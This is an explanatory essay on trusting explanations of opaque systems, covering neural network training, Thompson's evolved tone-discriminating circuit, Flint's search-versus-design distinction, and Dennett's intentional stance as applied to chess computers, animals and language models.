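# Trusting explanations from systems whose designers cannot say how they work

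## How evolution and training produce systems that nobody can explain

A system is opaque if its makers and users cannot explain how it works in terms they can follow, even if they can inspect every component. The human brain is opaque, and so are the neural networks behind most current artificial intelligence. Evolution produced brains, and training produces networks, without anyone figuring out how they work.

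People explain the behaviour of such systems anyway. Lawyers explain a defendant's conduct by his motives, and banks explain why their software refused a loan. An account of a system is any explanation, in words or another readable form, of why it did what it did. Some opaque systems also produce accounts of their own behaviour, called self-explanations. People give reasons for what they did, and chatbots produce explanations of their answers. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what accounts are, what makes one true of the system, and when a person has good enough evidence to rely on one.

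### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function that a computer evaluates. It consists of many small units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple fixed rule, such as replacing negative values with zero. The weights and a few similar constants are the network's parameters, and they determine its output for any input. A large network has billions of parameters, and nobody chooses their values by hand.

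Training sets the values. In supervised learning, which Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, describes, people supply pairs of inputs and correct outputs, for instance photographs with the labels "cat" and "dog". The parameters usually start at random. A program runs the network on some of the examples, measures the error with a formula known as the objective function, and uses calculus to work out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower that error. It then moves every parameter a little in the helpful direction and repeats the procedure, often millions of times. In symbols, one step is

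θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ is the list of parameters, L is the error, ∇L is its gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest) and η is a small step size.

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. Developers train it on very large amounts of text, then usually train it further to produce answers that people or automatic checks score highly. To generate a passage, a program repeatedly picks a fragment, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before a final answer. These steps become part of the input, so they can affect the answer. They also read like a report of how the model reached the answer, but nothing in this training guarantees that the report is correct.

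Natural selection, like this procedure, keeps variants that perform well. Offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' genes along with some mutations, and those whose traits suit their surroundings tend to leave more offspring. Over enough generations this produced eyes and brains. The mechanisms differ in important ways. Selection acts on a whole population and its mutations are random, whereas training usually adjusts a single network and uses calculus to find the direction of change. Training also has a target that a person wrote down. Taubes (1998), in *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, makes this point about computer programs that imitate evolution, which he thinks are closer to animal breeding than to evolution in the wild because the scientist knows what result he wants. But in breeding, in the wild and in training, a structure that performs well for a reason no one has noticed persists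 as readily as one that people can explain.

### Search and design

Alex Flint's essay *Search versus design* (2020) classes both evolution and machine training as search. In search, an engineer specifies an objective function and sets up a process that evaluates many possible artifacts and keeps the highest-ranked. Gradient training fits this description a little loosely, since each candidate differs only slightly from the previous one. Flint treats computing the error and its gradient as evaluating a candidate, and making the small change to the parameters as constructing the next one.

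People design bridges, air conditioners and most software by alternating between construction and factorization. Construction means putting available materials together until something works, and factorization means rearranging what exists into parts that a person can describe briefly. For example, a programmer who has written a long and subtle routine for finding the minimum of a function wraps it up, notes that it takes a function and a starting point and returns the minimum, and can then forget the details. Flint calls such a description a helpful story if it is simple and accurate. A simple story is easy for a human to understand with the concepts they already have, which is different from being short in some abstract sense. A story is accurate if someone can treat the artifact as though it really were that simple without being harmed or surprised. He adds that a good story also indicates,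 as far as possible, where it is imprecise.

An artifact together with its helpful story is an abstraction layer. A comprehensible artifact is an abstraction layer whose parts are themselves comprehensible artifacts, joined by only a limited amount of extra construction. Because the definition is recursive and the joining material is limited, a sceptical reader can check the story at one level by going down to the next, without having to absorb more than a fixed amount at once. A car meets this definition, but a tree still does not after centuries of botany. A network that labels pictures of cats and dogs falls in between. A programmer can use it as a building block because it has a helpful story at the top level (a picture goes in, a label with a probability comes out), but there are no helpful stories for the levels below.

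On this view, search builds systems without dividing them into parts that can be understood separately. Flint offers a counting argument for why the results are unwieldy. Only a tiny minority of the programs that one could write in a given language are readable, and the same is presumably true of the settings of a neural network's parameters. Scoring only performance does not steer the search toward that minority, and even if the search started there, each step would probably lead away from it. The argument describes a default that allows exceptions. Flint grants that bodies and trees contain subsystems, perhaps because a genome can store only so much information, and the extent to which search produces comprehensible parts is disputed.

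While building a system, a designer shapes it so that it will have a simple and accurate explanation, and may reject a version that works but can't be explained that way. Anyone who wants to explain a system produced by search has to fit the explanation to a finished object. A post hoc explanation is one that someone constructs after the system exists or has acted, and that played no part in building it.

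An explanation of a designed system can still be false. While writing a small script, Flint received an error code that conventionally means access was refused, so he spent time changing how the script authenticated itself. In fact, the online service returned that code for projects that did not exist yet. Flint had assumed a simple, familiar explanation without reading the documentation, and he corrected it by trying names of projects that did and did not exist.

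### Sorting integers by network and by program

Flint considers someone who needs a procedure that sorts lists of integers correctly every time but who knows none of the textbook algorithms. That person can train a neural network or write a program from scratch. The task suits training unusually well. There is no dispute about what counts as sorted, so the training signal is perfectly consistent. A computer can generate unlimited examples, and the person knows exactly what kinds of input can occur. Flint asks whether, if the network passes every test, anyone should use it where a single wrong output would kill someone.

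Passing the tests does not settle what the network does beyond them. However many lists the person tries, infinitely many remain, and every set of tests has a longest list and a largest integer. Even within a small range, tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible lists. There are 10³⁰ different lists of ten integers between 0 and 999, and a machine that checked a billion of them every second would need about 30 trillion years to finish. Random sampling can still support a modest claim. If a million lists drawn at random all come out right, the network's failure rate on lists drawn in the same way is very probably below about three in a million. This does not rule out failures, and the bound does not apply to lists from some other source.

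A hand-written program can be proved correct. Take a program that finds the smallest number in a list and moves it to the first place, then finds the smallest of the remaining numbers and moves it to the second place, and so on. After k rounds, the first k places hold the k smallest numbers in order. This is true after one round, and if it is true after k rounds, the next round makes it true after k + 1, so it is true at the end for a list of any length. The proof assumes that the computer executes the program correctly, but it does not depend on which lists anyone tried. It is short because the parts of the program match the steps of the argument.

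The network never had a design, so to be similarly confident about it, Flint would have to work one out. He would examine the operations and coefficients in each layer, trace particular integers through the network, and write pseudocode for larger and larger pieces before trying to verify the whole.

The sorting example is unfair to machine learning, as Flint partly acknowledges. Sorting has a known direct solution, and machine learning is meant for problems that have none. The demand for perfection is also unusual. When a few errors are tolerable and new inputs resemble earlier ones, a long record of passed tests may be enough. Flint accepts testing alone for simple artifacts but argues that sophisticated ones need more. He cites aviation, where the US regulator approves a new aircraft based on both flight tests and the manufacturer's description of each subsystem and how it works.

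### A circuit that evolved on a chip

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a computer scientist at the University of Sussex, used a computer search to produce a circuit that was small enough to draw on one page but that nobody could explain. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) reports the experiment. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by loading new settings into the chip's memory. The chip had 64 × 64 cells, each of which could perform a simple logical operation and pass signals to its four neighbours. Thompson used only a corner of 10 × 10 cells, which took 1800 bits to configure.

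The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial with a clock, since the circuit could count ticks between the peaks of the wave, but Thompson supplied no clock or timing components. Each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, the periods of the tones were by his estimate five orders of magnitude longer, and many people thought the task impossible.

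The search began with 50 random strings of 1800 bits. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was

fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ Σ₁ − k₂ Σ₁₀ |

where Σ₁ is the total for the five low tones, Σ₁₀ is the total for the five high ones, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. A circuit therefore scored well if its average output differed between the tones, whichever way round. Thompson had to tune the constants so that a circuit which merely copied its input to its output scored zero. Without that correction, such useless circuits earned a little credit and the search got stuck on them. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from parents that the program chose with a preference for high scores, with an average of 2.7 mutations each.

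The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. By generation 220, the best one was copying the input. By generation 650, the output stayed mostly high for the low tone, and by generation 2800 it was correct except for rapid glitches. The last stray spikes disappeared at about generation 4100. Thompson stopped at generation 5000, after two to three weeks, with a circuit whose output looked perfect on the oscilloscope.

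Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. A program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at a constant 0 or 1, and measured the score again, releasing the cell if the score dropped. Thompson used an oscilloscope to look for effects too small for the program to detect. In the end, 32 of the 100 cells were enough for the circuit to work. A few of the cells that he could not fix without harming performance had no connected path to the output. Fixing any one of these in the top-left corner of the array caused only unwanted pulses or a short delay, but fixing the one at the bottom right degraded the circuit severely, although its result went to none of its neighbours. Thompson suggested that these cells affected others through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

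The number of unconnected cells is less clear than retellings suggest. Thompson gives no count in the text. Davidson (1997), in *Creatures from primordial silicon*, reports five in addition to the 32 and says the circuit stopped working without them, which is a stronger effect than Thompson measured. Taubes counts the unconnected cells among the 32.

Human designers deliberately avoid such effects. Thompson observes that an engineer designing such a circuit on paper would have to solve equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon at once. Engineers instead break a system into parts they can understand separately, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels. This is Flint's factorization, reached here through electronics. The search had no such restriction, so it kept whatever the silicon happened to do. The cells were meant to be logic gates, but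 the feedback loops used them as analogue amplifiers. Thompson told Davidson, "I don't have the faintest idea how it works."

He and a colleague later found that the unconnected cells lay on or beside the paths of signals with critical timing, and that changing the delays of those signals in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. They could also explain how most of the circuit turned a small initial difference into a clean output, but they could not identify the subtle property of the chip that produced the difference.

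Like its method, the circuit's weaknesses were unplanned. It worked perfectly over the 10 °C range that the laboratory happened to pass through during the run, but its output began to flicker when Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt bulb or cooled it by opening the windows on a breezy evening. The best circuit also lost about 7 per cent of its score when it was moved to a different patch of the same chip. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and 100 further generations restored full performance.

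Engineers disagreed at the time about whether ignorance of the mechanism mattered. Inman Harvey, who led Thompson's research centre, asked in Davidson's article how acceptable a safety-critical part would be if nobody knew how it worked. Pierre Marchal, a Swiss researcher in computer architecture, replied that no one tests every possibility inside an ordinary microprocessor either. Both men thought that exhaustive testing under all likely conditions could make such chips safe. But it is difficult to list those conditions without the understanding of the mechanism that engineers rely on for much of the list when they test a designed circuit. Taubes reports that some of Thompson's circuits had come to depend on the activity of the desktop computer that ran the search, which few testers would have thought to list as a condition. One of these circuits failed during a public demonstration after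 Thompson slightly changed the computer's program.

### Kinds of opacity

The philosopher Zerilli grades machine-learning models by how much of their workings a person can grasp. A model is fathomable if a person can consider all of it at once and could step through every calculation from input to prediction in a reasonable time. It is intelligible if a person can inspect it piece by piece. It is tractable if it consists of definite, computable operations, whether or not anyone can see what they do together.

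| Kind of system | Examples | Tractable | Intelligible | Fathomable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | simple linear regression | yes | yes | yes |
| Intermediate | long rule lists, random forests | yes | yes | no |
| Complex | convolutional networks, humans | yes | no | no |

A linear model computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ from n inputs. A model with three inputs is easy to hold in mind. No one can do this with ten thousand, but w₇ still gives the effect of raising x₇ by one, whatever the other inputs are. Neural networks lack this property. Even in a single unit that computes the larger of 0 and x₁ − x₂, a small rise in x₁ has no effect when x₁ is well below x₂, and a network combines a great many such units. Zerilli borrows the phrase "mathematical glass box" for a network's full list of parameters and operations. The list is exact, but it does not show what each part contributes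 to a decision.

Zerilli holds that all technical systems are tractable. Thompson's circuit is a difficult case for this claim, at least if its configuration counts as the formal description. Anyone can read all 1800 bits, but the output also depends on the physics of a particular patch of silicon. A network on a digital computer is easier because its parameters and arithmetic determine the output, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The only difficulty is understanding how they do so.

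Zerilli connects his grades to an older distinction. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, separated the question of what a system computes and why from the question of how. The theory of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, is the same whether a computer program or an arrangement of lenses carries out the transform. A problem that divides in this way has a Type 1 theory. Other problems can be solved only by many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description", and these have a Type 2 theory. Marr's candidate was protein folding. Only a few of the possible interactions matter at each moment, but those few are decisive, so a simplified theory that leaves out some interactions will fail if most interactions matter at some stage. Marr regarded the two types as the ends of a spectrum.

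Zerilli holds that deep networks admit only Type 2 explanations. Marr gives a reason to treat that verdict as provisional, because failing to find a Type 1 theory does not prove that none exists, and a large working program can hide the decisions that would have revealed one. He also warned that a neat theory may predict performance very often and still misdescribe what produces it. We can state exactly what the sorting network computes, since its output must contain the same integers as its input in increasing order, but how it does so may remain unknown. Nobody has a comparable statement of what recognising a cat involves, even as a task.

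When no designer can explain a system, the explanation has to come from somewhere else. An observer can watch the system's behaviour and explain it by what the system seems to want and believe, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance. The system can explain itself, as a person does when giving reasons or a language model does in a chain of thought. Or investigators can inspect its insides and trace the causes of the output, as Thompson did when he held the cells of his circuit constant and watched what changed.

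## The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) argued that people predict most complicated things by treating them as agents with beliefs and desires. He called this the intentional stance. In philosophy, "intentional" describes states that are about something, such as a belief about the weather, and not mainly acting on purpose. Dennett compared this stance with two others, the physical stance and the design stance, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), and he was still using the scheme in *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007).

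### Three ways to predict a thing

An observer who takes the physical stance predicts a thing's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature, as a cook does with a pot left on the burner. According to Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, physical scientists assume that this method always works in principle, quantum effects aside. In practice it is hopeless for a chess computer, because nobody could track the state of every component from one move to the next.

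From the design stance, the observer ignores the materials and assumes that every part will do its job. Almost anyone can look at an alarm clock and tell when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. Design descriptions come at several levels. An engineer can describe a computer as a set of switches, as a set of multipliers, or as routines that propose moves and test their consequences. Predictions from the design stance fail when something breaks. If someone pumps the alarm clock full of liquid helium, the observer has to use physics to predict what it will do.

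An observer taking the intentional stance assumes that the thing works well and will therefore do whatever is most rational given its goals and information.

| Stance | What the observer needs to know | What the observer assumes | What makes the prediction fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | the exact physical state and the laws of nature | nothing about purpose | wrong measurements, or too much to calculate |
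| Design | what the parts are for | every part works | breakdown |
| Intentional | goals and available information | every part works and the design is good | breakdown, poor design, or a mistake about the goals or information |

Each stance in the table takes less work than the one above it but adds a risk. The choice between them is practical, and the same person can use the intentional stance to play against a machine, the design stance to improve its program, and the physical stance to repair it.

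### Predicting a chess computer

To use the intentional stance, an observer first decides to treat something as a rational agent. She then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. Finally, she predicts that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires should do.

*True Believers* gives rules for working out which beliefs and desires an agent ought to have. The observer assumes that the agent believes every truth that matters to it and that its experience has made available. Someone sitting in a lecture room could learn the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but normally has no belief about it because it doesn't interest them. False beliefs need a special history, made up mostly of true beliefs. A man may wrongly believe a rumour because he correctly believes that Jones told him and that Jones is clever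 and had no wish to deceive him. The observer also attributes basic desires, such as those for survival, food and comfort, and then desires for whatever the agent believes is a means to these ends. The observer starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and revises that assumption downward when the evidence requires it.

Suppose a person playing a chess computer has just attacked its undefended queen with a bishop. The computer's goals are to checkmate her and, to that end, to keep its valuable pieces. Its information is the position on the board and perhaps something about the opponent, such as that she cannot see four moves ahead. Most legal moves would lose the queen for nothing, so she predicts that the computer will move the queen, defend it, or make a bigger threat elsewhere. Dennett guesses that only about half a dozen legal moves in a typical position have any merit,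 so the stance narrows the possibilities considerably even when it does not single out one move.

A prediction from the intentional stance does not refer to how the program works, so it would be the same for a human opponent, or for two programs that had nothing in common except their skill. The observer needs to know what the player is trying to achieve and what information it has, and she needs some reason to think that it chooses its moves well. She does not need to know the designer's plan, or even to assume that there was one. In 1971 Dennett already thought that the best chess computers had become too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance.

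The method can fail in several ways. A faulty component can produce a move that makes no sense. A program with a blind spot will blunder in certain positions, and an observer who assumes good play cannot tell which ones. She may also be wrong about what information the computer has, or be too weak a player to find the best move. This last problem is now the most common, because chess programs are much stronger than any human player. A grandmaster can be almost certain that such a program will beat him and still be unable to predict its next move.

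### A designer that understands nothing

The design stance can apply to things without a designer, although it seems to presuppose one. The 1971 definition allows the functions in a design to be "intended or observed", so a part's function can be either what its maker intended it to do or what it actually contributes to the working of the whole. These usually coincide in a clock, but a kidney has no maker, so the function of its parts can only be what they contribute.

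Dennett imagines travellers who reach a distant planet whose inhabitants move about, multiply and decay but otherwise resemble nothing on Earth. If these creatures evolved by natural selection, the travellers can assume that they respond to common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce. The travellers can then work out what dangers and benefits the environment holds and what information would be useful to such a creature, and attribute beliefs and desires accordingly. Nobody designed the creatures, but natural selection gives the travellers the same reason to expect good performance that a competent programmer gives someone playing against a chess computer.

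Dennett later called the reasons behind such designs free-floating rationales. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, and has good reason to, because it then gets all the food. The chick does not know this reason, and the behaviour evolved without anyone knowing it. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett called this competence without comprehension, and compared a termite mound with the similar-looking Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. Gaudí had drawings and arguments for his building, but no termite knows how the mound is structured or why it works.

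*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) applies the same idea to thinking. Selection can lead a system to follow a wise rule that isn't written anywhere inside it, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. An observer can therefore be right that an animal behaves as though it followed a rule, but wrong to look for the rule in its brain.

Biologists who ask what an organ is for are reverse engineering it. William Harvey, the seventeenth-century physician, noticed that the valves in the veins would let blood flow towards the heart but not away from it. He tested this by pressing on the veins of a tied arm, and used the result to argue that blood circulates. The assumption that the valves had a function suggested an experiment that could have shown the opposite of what he expected.

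Thompson's evolved circuit shows where this method can fail. The function of the whole circuit is clear, because Thompson scored it on telling two tones apart. But a wiring diagram would show no function for the cells with no connection to the output, and anyone relying on it would have wrongly predicted that holding one of those cells constant would have no effect. Selection gives evidence about the function of whatever was scored, which here was the whole circuit. It does not ensure that the circuit divides into parts with one job each, so investigators have to test that by experiment.

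### The dispute over adaptationism

Even at the level of whole traits, the assumption of good design can be abused. The best-known complaint is *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), by the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. A spandrel, as they used the word, is a tapering triangular space that appears where a dome rests on rounded arches. Arches that meet at right angles under a dome leave these spaces whether or not anyone plans to decorate them. But in St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the mosaics fit the spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for the mosaics.

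Gould and Lewontin accused many of their colleagues of the visitor's mistake. These biologists divided an organism into traits and invented a use for each. When evidence refuted a proposed use, they invented another, so they never tested the assumption that the trait was an adaptation. The tiny forelimbs of *Tyrannosaurus* may well have been useful, but that would not explain their size, since the animal inherited forelimbs from ancestors that had larger ones. A trait can also be a by-product of growth, a result of chance, or a leftover.

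The intentional stance is open to the same charge, because an observer who can choose both the beliefs and the desires can make almost any behaviour look rational. Dennett himself describes this circularity. If a man is standing under a tree, we can infer that he believes it is raining if we assume he wants to stay dry. We can infer that he wants to stay dry from the fact that he is standing there, if we assume he believes the tree will shelter him.

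Dennett replied to Gould and Lewontin in a 1983 article on animal minds, subtitled *The "Panglossian Paradigm" Defended*. He agreed that lazy adaptationists tell stories without testing them, but defended assuming optimal design as a way to find hypotheses to test. His main example was the vervet monkey, which gives different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Observers had reported that a vervet whose group was losing a fight gave the leopard call when there was no leopard. Both groups ran for the trees, and the fight stopped. The monkey may have wanted its rivals to believe that a leopard was near, or the call may have been a simple reaction to stress. The two readings imply different things about when the monkey should call, so researchers can set up situations that distinguish them. Dennett argued that assuming optimality also helps reveal imperfections, because an investigator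 who has worked out what a well-designed animal would do can notice when a real one does something else.

This answers the charge for investigators who commit to a prediction before they see the evidence, but not for those who infer a function from a good story alone. The philosopher Stephen Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, raises a further difficulty that applies even where selection has worked well. Selection favours beliefs that help an animal reproduce, and these need not be true. An animal with many foods to choose from does well to treat as poisonous anything that resembles a food that once made it ill. If avoiding a safe food does it 1 unit of harm and eating a poisonous one does it 100, it should avoid anything with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being poisonous, and most of what it avoids may be safe.

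A defender of the stance could say that this animal correctly believes the food might be poisonous and strongly dislikes being ill. That description and the one that gives the animal a false belief both predict that it will leave the food alone. To choose between them, an observer would need to see how the animal behaves in other situations, such as when it is starving. If the animal is simple enough, the two descriptions may predict the same behavior in every situation.

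### Thermostats, lecterns and real patterns

Dennett applies the stance widely, even to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough. He excludes his lectern, although one could suppose that it believes itself to be at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The stance doesn't help predict what the lectern will do, because everyone already knew it would stay where it is and chose the beliefs and desires to match.

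By that test, though, the thermostat is a believer only for people who do not understand thermostats. The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed the point by imagining Martians who could predict every human movement from particle physics alone. To them, people would be no different from thermostats. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can calculate the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians do not know this, they have missed a pattern that exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions.

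Dennett treats the difference between thermostats and people as one of degree. A thermostat's simple control device could also regulate the water level in a tank, so its internal state concerns heat only because someone has connected it to a heat sensor and a boiler. Suppose engineers give it an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to know that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do without reorganisation, and it makes more sense to call its states beliefs about heat and about this room. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* draws a firmer line with what it calls a unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways in response to many sensory inputs, and its desire for food unites these cases, while no single chemical explanation covers just them. In an ordinary thermostat, one mechanism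 already covers every case, so on this condition talk of belief adds nothing.

*Real Patterns* uses compression to make the claim of objectivity more precise. A picture might have ten rows of ninety dots, with each row alternating between ten black dots and ten white ones. Someone can send it dot by dot in 900 bits, or send the short rule instead. If a few dots are wrong, the sender adds a list of exceptions. It takes about ten bits to name one dot out of 900, so nine exceptions take about 90 bits plus the rule, still far fewer than 900. With enough random errors, the rule and its exceptions are no shorter than the full list of dots. Dennett proposes calling a pattern real if a description that uses it can be shorter than the full list, even if nobody ever finds that description.

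His larger example is the Game of Life, a simulation invented by the mathematician John Conway, which runs on a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each tick, a square will be on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, keep its state if exactly two are on, and be off otherwise. This rule is the grid's entire physics, and anyone who applies it can predict the future perfectly. Some configurations appear to move across the grid, and others destroy the moving ones on contact. Engineers could in principle use these pieces to build a general-purpose computer that runs a chess program. One estimate is that a self-reproducing machine of this kind would need about ten trillion squares, enough to fill a screen three kilometres wide. To predict one chess move from the physical stance, an observer would have to update all those squares through hundreds of thousands of ticks. An observer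 who recognised the chess player could make a good guess by thinking about the chess position, though the guess could be wrong if the program plays badly or if debris drifts in and breaks the machine.

She would first need a scheme for translating squares into chess moves. This leaves a gap, because with a sufficiently long and arbitrary dictionary, someone could translate the changing state of a brick wall into a game of chess, even though the chess would come entirely from the dictionary. To address this, Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, which measures how difficult it is to interpret the physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be able to do the interpreting.

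### Block's table machine

*Precis of the intentional stance* (Dennett, 1988) counts a system as intentional if the stance predicts and explains its behavior, "whatever its innards". Ned Block had already imagined a machine to show what is wrong with such a view. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side responds sensibly. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything exchanged so far and prints the next line. It converses as well as a person for an hour, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster because the programmers had done all the thinking.

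The usual reply, which Dennett shared, is that nobody could build Block's machine. If the machine produces only 100 words in a conversation and has ten sensible choices for each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations, but only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block knew this, but he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition is wrong if it misclassifies even an imaginary machine.

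Block seems to be right on the conceptual question, unless one is willing to call the table a believer. The size of the table matters more to someone faced with a real system. Dennett argues that his criterion looks shallow but severely restricts what can be inside anything that meets it. A device that fits in a room and talks sensibly about whatever a visitor raises cannot be looking up whole conversations, so it must produce its answers in some more compact way. The argument is weaker when the questions are few or familiar, since a real machine can easily store the answers to a standard test.

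### Irrational agents

Everyday psychology easily explains people's mistakes, but Stich thinks Dennett's version cannot. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives change that is two cents short, we naturally conclude that he is not yet good at sums, rather than that he is cheating or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. An astronaut sends his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. A man buys and eats a chocolate bar although he knows it will give him a week of painful hives. If only ideally rational agents have beliefs and desires, these ordinary descriptions are incoherent, and so are the findings of psychologists who study errors in reasoning.

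Stich also describes two factory employees. Oscar, a safety engineer, failed to stop an operation that led to an explosion. His data implied an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a sign of danger, but no one proved the theorem needed to derive it until six months later. Otto had memorised the instruction to evacuate the building when a red light flashed. He was paying attention and saw it flash, but did nothing because it never occurred to him to evacuate. We excuse Oscar and find Otto baffling, although both failed to draw a conclusion that followed from what they believed. Stich argues that we react differently because we imagine ourselves in the other person's place and expect the mistakes we might make ourselves.

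The 1971 paper already contains part of the answer. Dennett imagines a population of poor chess players whose games average three illegal moves that neither side notices. They are still playing chess, though badly, rather than a variant that permits three illegal moves. In the same way, rationality is the standard that makes something count as a belief, even though people fall short of it. Predicting the lapses themselves requires the design or physical stance. *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), a direct reply to Stich, returns to the lemonade stand. When a customer points out the error, we expect the boy to look surprised, blush, and hand over two cents, because we think he believed he had given the right change and did not want to cheat anyone. These predictions all assume that he is rational. The slip in subtraction is the one point where it is unclear exactly what he believed.

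Dennett's reply accounts for the child's blush, but customers also predict the arithmetic mistake. They do so from rough knowledge of how children learn arithmetic and of the errors they once made themselves. They can know this about other people because other people have similar brains and schooling. They have no comparable guide to the errors of an evolved circuit or a neural network. For those systems, assuming rationality may work well until it fails, with no warning of where it will fail.

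### Rival interpretations that work equally well

Two observers can also disagree about what an agent believes and still predict its behavior equally well. *Real Patterns* describes Brown and Jones, who agree about most but not all of the beliefs and desires of a woman named Ella, so they sometimes bet on different outcomes. Suppose each makes 1,000 predictions. They agree on 900 and get 860 of them right. They disagree on the other 100, and each is right 50 times. Both have 910 correct predictions, and if there is no pattern in who is right when they disagree, neither can use the other's successes to improve.

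Brown and Jones may disagree about something important, such as whether Ella will kill herself. Dennett argues that if Brown predicts that she will and turns out to be right, he need not have understood her better than Jones did. Jones can attribute his error to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order steak or lobster. A closer look at Ella's brain just before the event would no doubt have favoured Brown, but looking there means leaving the intentional stance for a more detailed one. Dennett concludes that there may be two equally real patterns in one person's behaviour and no deeper fact about which of them gives her real beliefs.

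The philosopher Donald Davidson also accepted that rival interpretations could be equally good, but he compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett objects that the two scales never lead to different bets, whereas the interpretations of Ella do. He still rejects an interpretation as wrong if its defender has to claim that Ella took the bullets for chocolates in foil and so did not think the gun was loaded, and then has to explain that fantasy with another one.

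### Which agent a language model's stated beliefs belong to

Brown and Jones are clearly both interpreting Ella, but it is less clear whom an observer of a language model is interpreting, because the same network can write as a physicist in one conversation and as a believer in a flat Earth in the next. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, recommends describing a chatbot as playing a character, and illustrates the idea with the game of twenty questions. A person who thinks of an object for the game normally sticks to it. But if a user asks a chatbot to reveal its object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Until then, an observer could have predicted the conversation well by attributing to the chatbot a fixed belief about the object.

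Philosophers and developers have since tried to say what the interpreter should be interpreting. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers says that a system has quasi-beliefs if its behaviour can be interpreted in terms of beliefs, whether or not it is conscious. He distinguishes several things that might have them, including the trained model, a running instance of it, and the thread of a single conversation. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic, proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters by predicting large amounts of human writing, and that further training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this view, a user who asks a chatbot for its opinion mostly gets the Assistant's. The paper leaves open whether the network also has goals of its own, separate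 from the character's.

Dennett died before Chalmers and the Anthropic researchers published these proposals, but his chess player in the Game of Life suggests how he might have approached them. An observer of the grid attributes the goal of checkmate to the chess player, not to the squares. Similarly, interpreting the character is the right way to predict the next line of a role-play, while interpreting the Assistant is a better way to predict how the chatbot will treat a new user who has given it no instructions. Neither helps much in predicting which strange prompt will make the network switch characters, since that depends on the network and its training. All of these patterns can be real at once, and someone who relies on a chatbot needs to know which one covers the situation she will use it in.

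A language model's statements about what it believes are weaker evidence than a person's. Dennett held that what people say they believe is normally the best guide to what they do believe, because a capacity to communicate would not have evolved unless it mostly transmitted truths. A language model's training provides no similar assurance, and the model can produce the same sentence as a statement of the Assistant's view or as a line in a play. A better test is whether the stated belief also shapes other behaviour. If a model says that a bridge is unsafe, an observer can check whether it avoids the bridge when planning a route for a lorry, and whether it still does so when the request is worded differently or comes in a new conversation.

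### What a successful prediction shows about inner workings

An instrumentalist about beliefs treats them as devices for calculating what a system will do, much as a navigator uses lines of longitude. On this view, a successful prediction shows only that the mechanism, whatever it is, produces the predicted kind of behaviour. Stich illustrates the position with Dennett's example of a woman, Mary, and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes match Mary's as closely as one likes. Sally gives the same outputs as Ruth for the same inputs but calculates them differently, so her delays and slips may not match Mary's. All three act alike when described in ordinary terms, and the same beliefs and desires predict their behaviour equally well.

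Dennett gives the example of asking a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is. It is safe to predict that more than nine hundred will answer thirty-five, and the prediction would be just as safe for Martian mathematicians with completely different brains. It depends on the mathematicians being good at arithmetic and willing to answer, so its success cannot confirm any particular theory of how they calculate.

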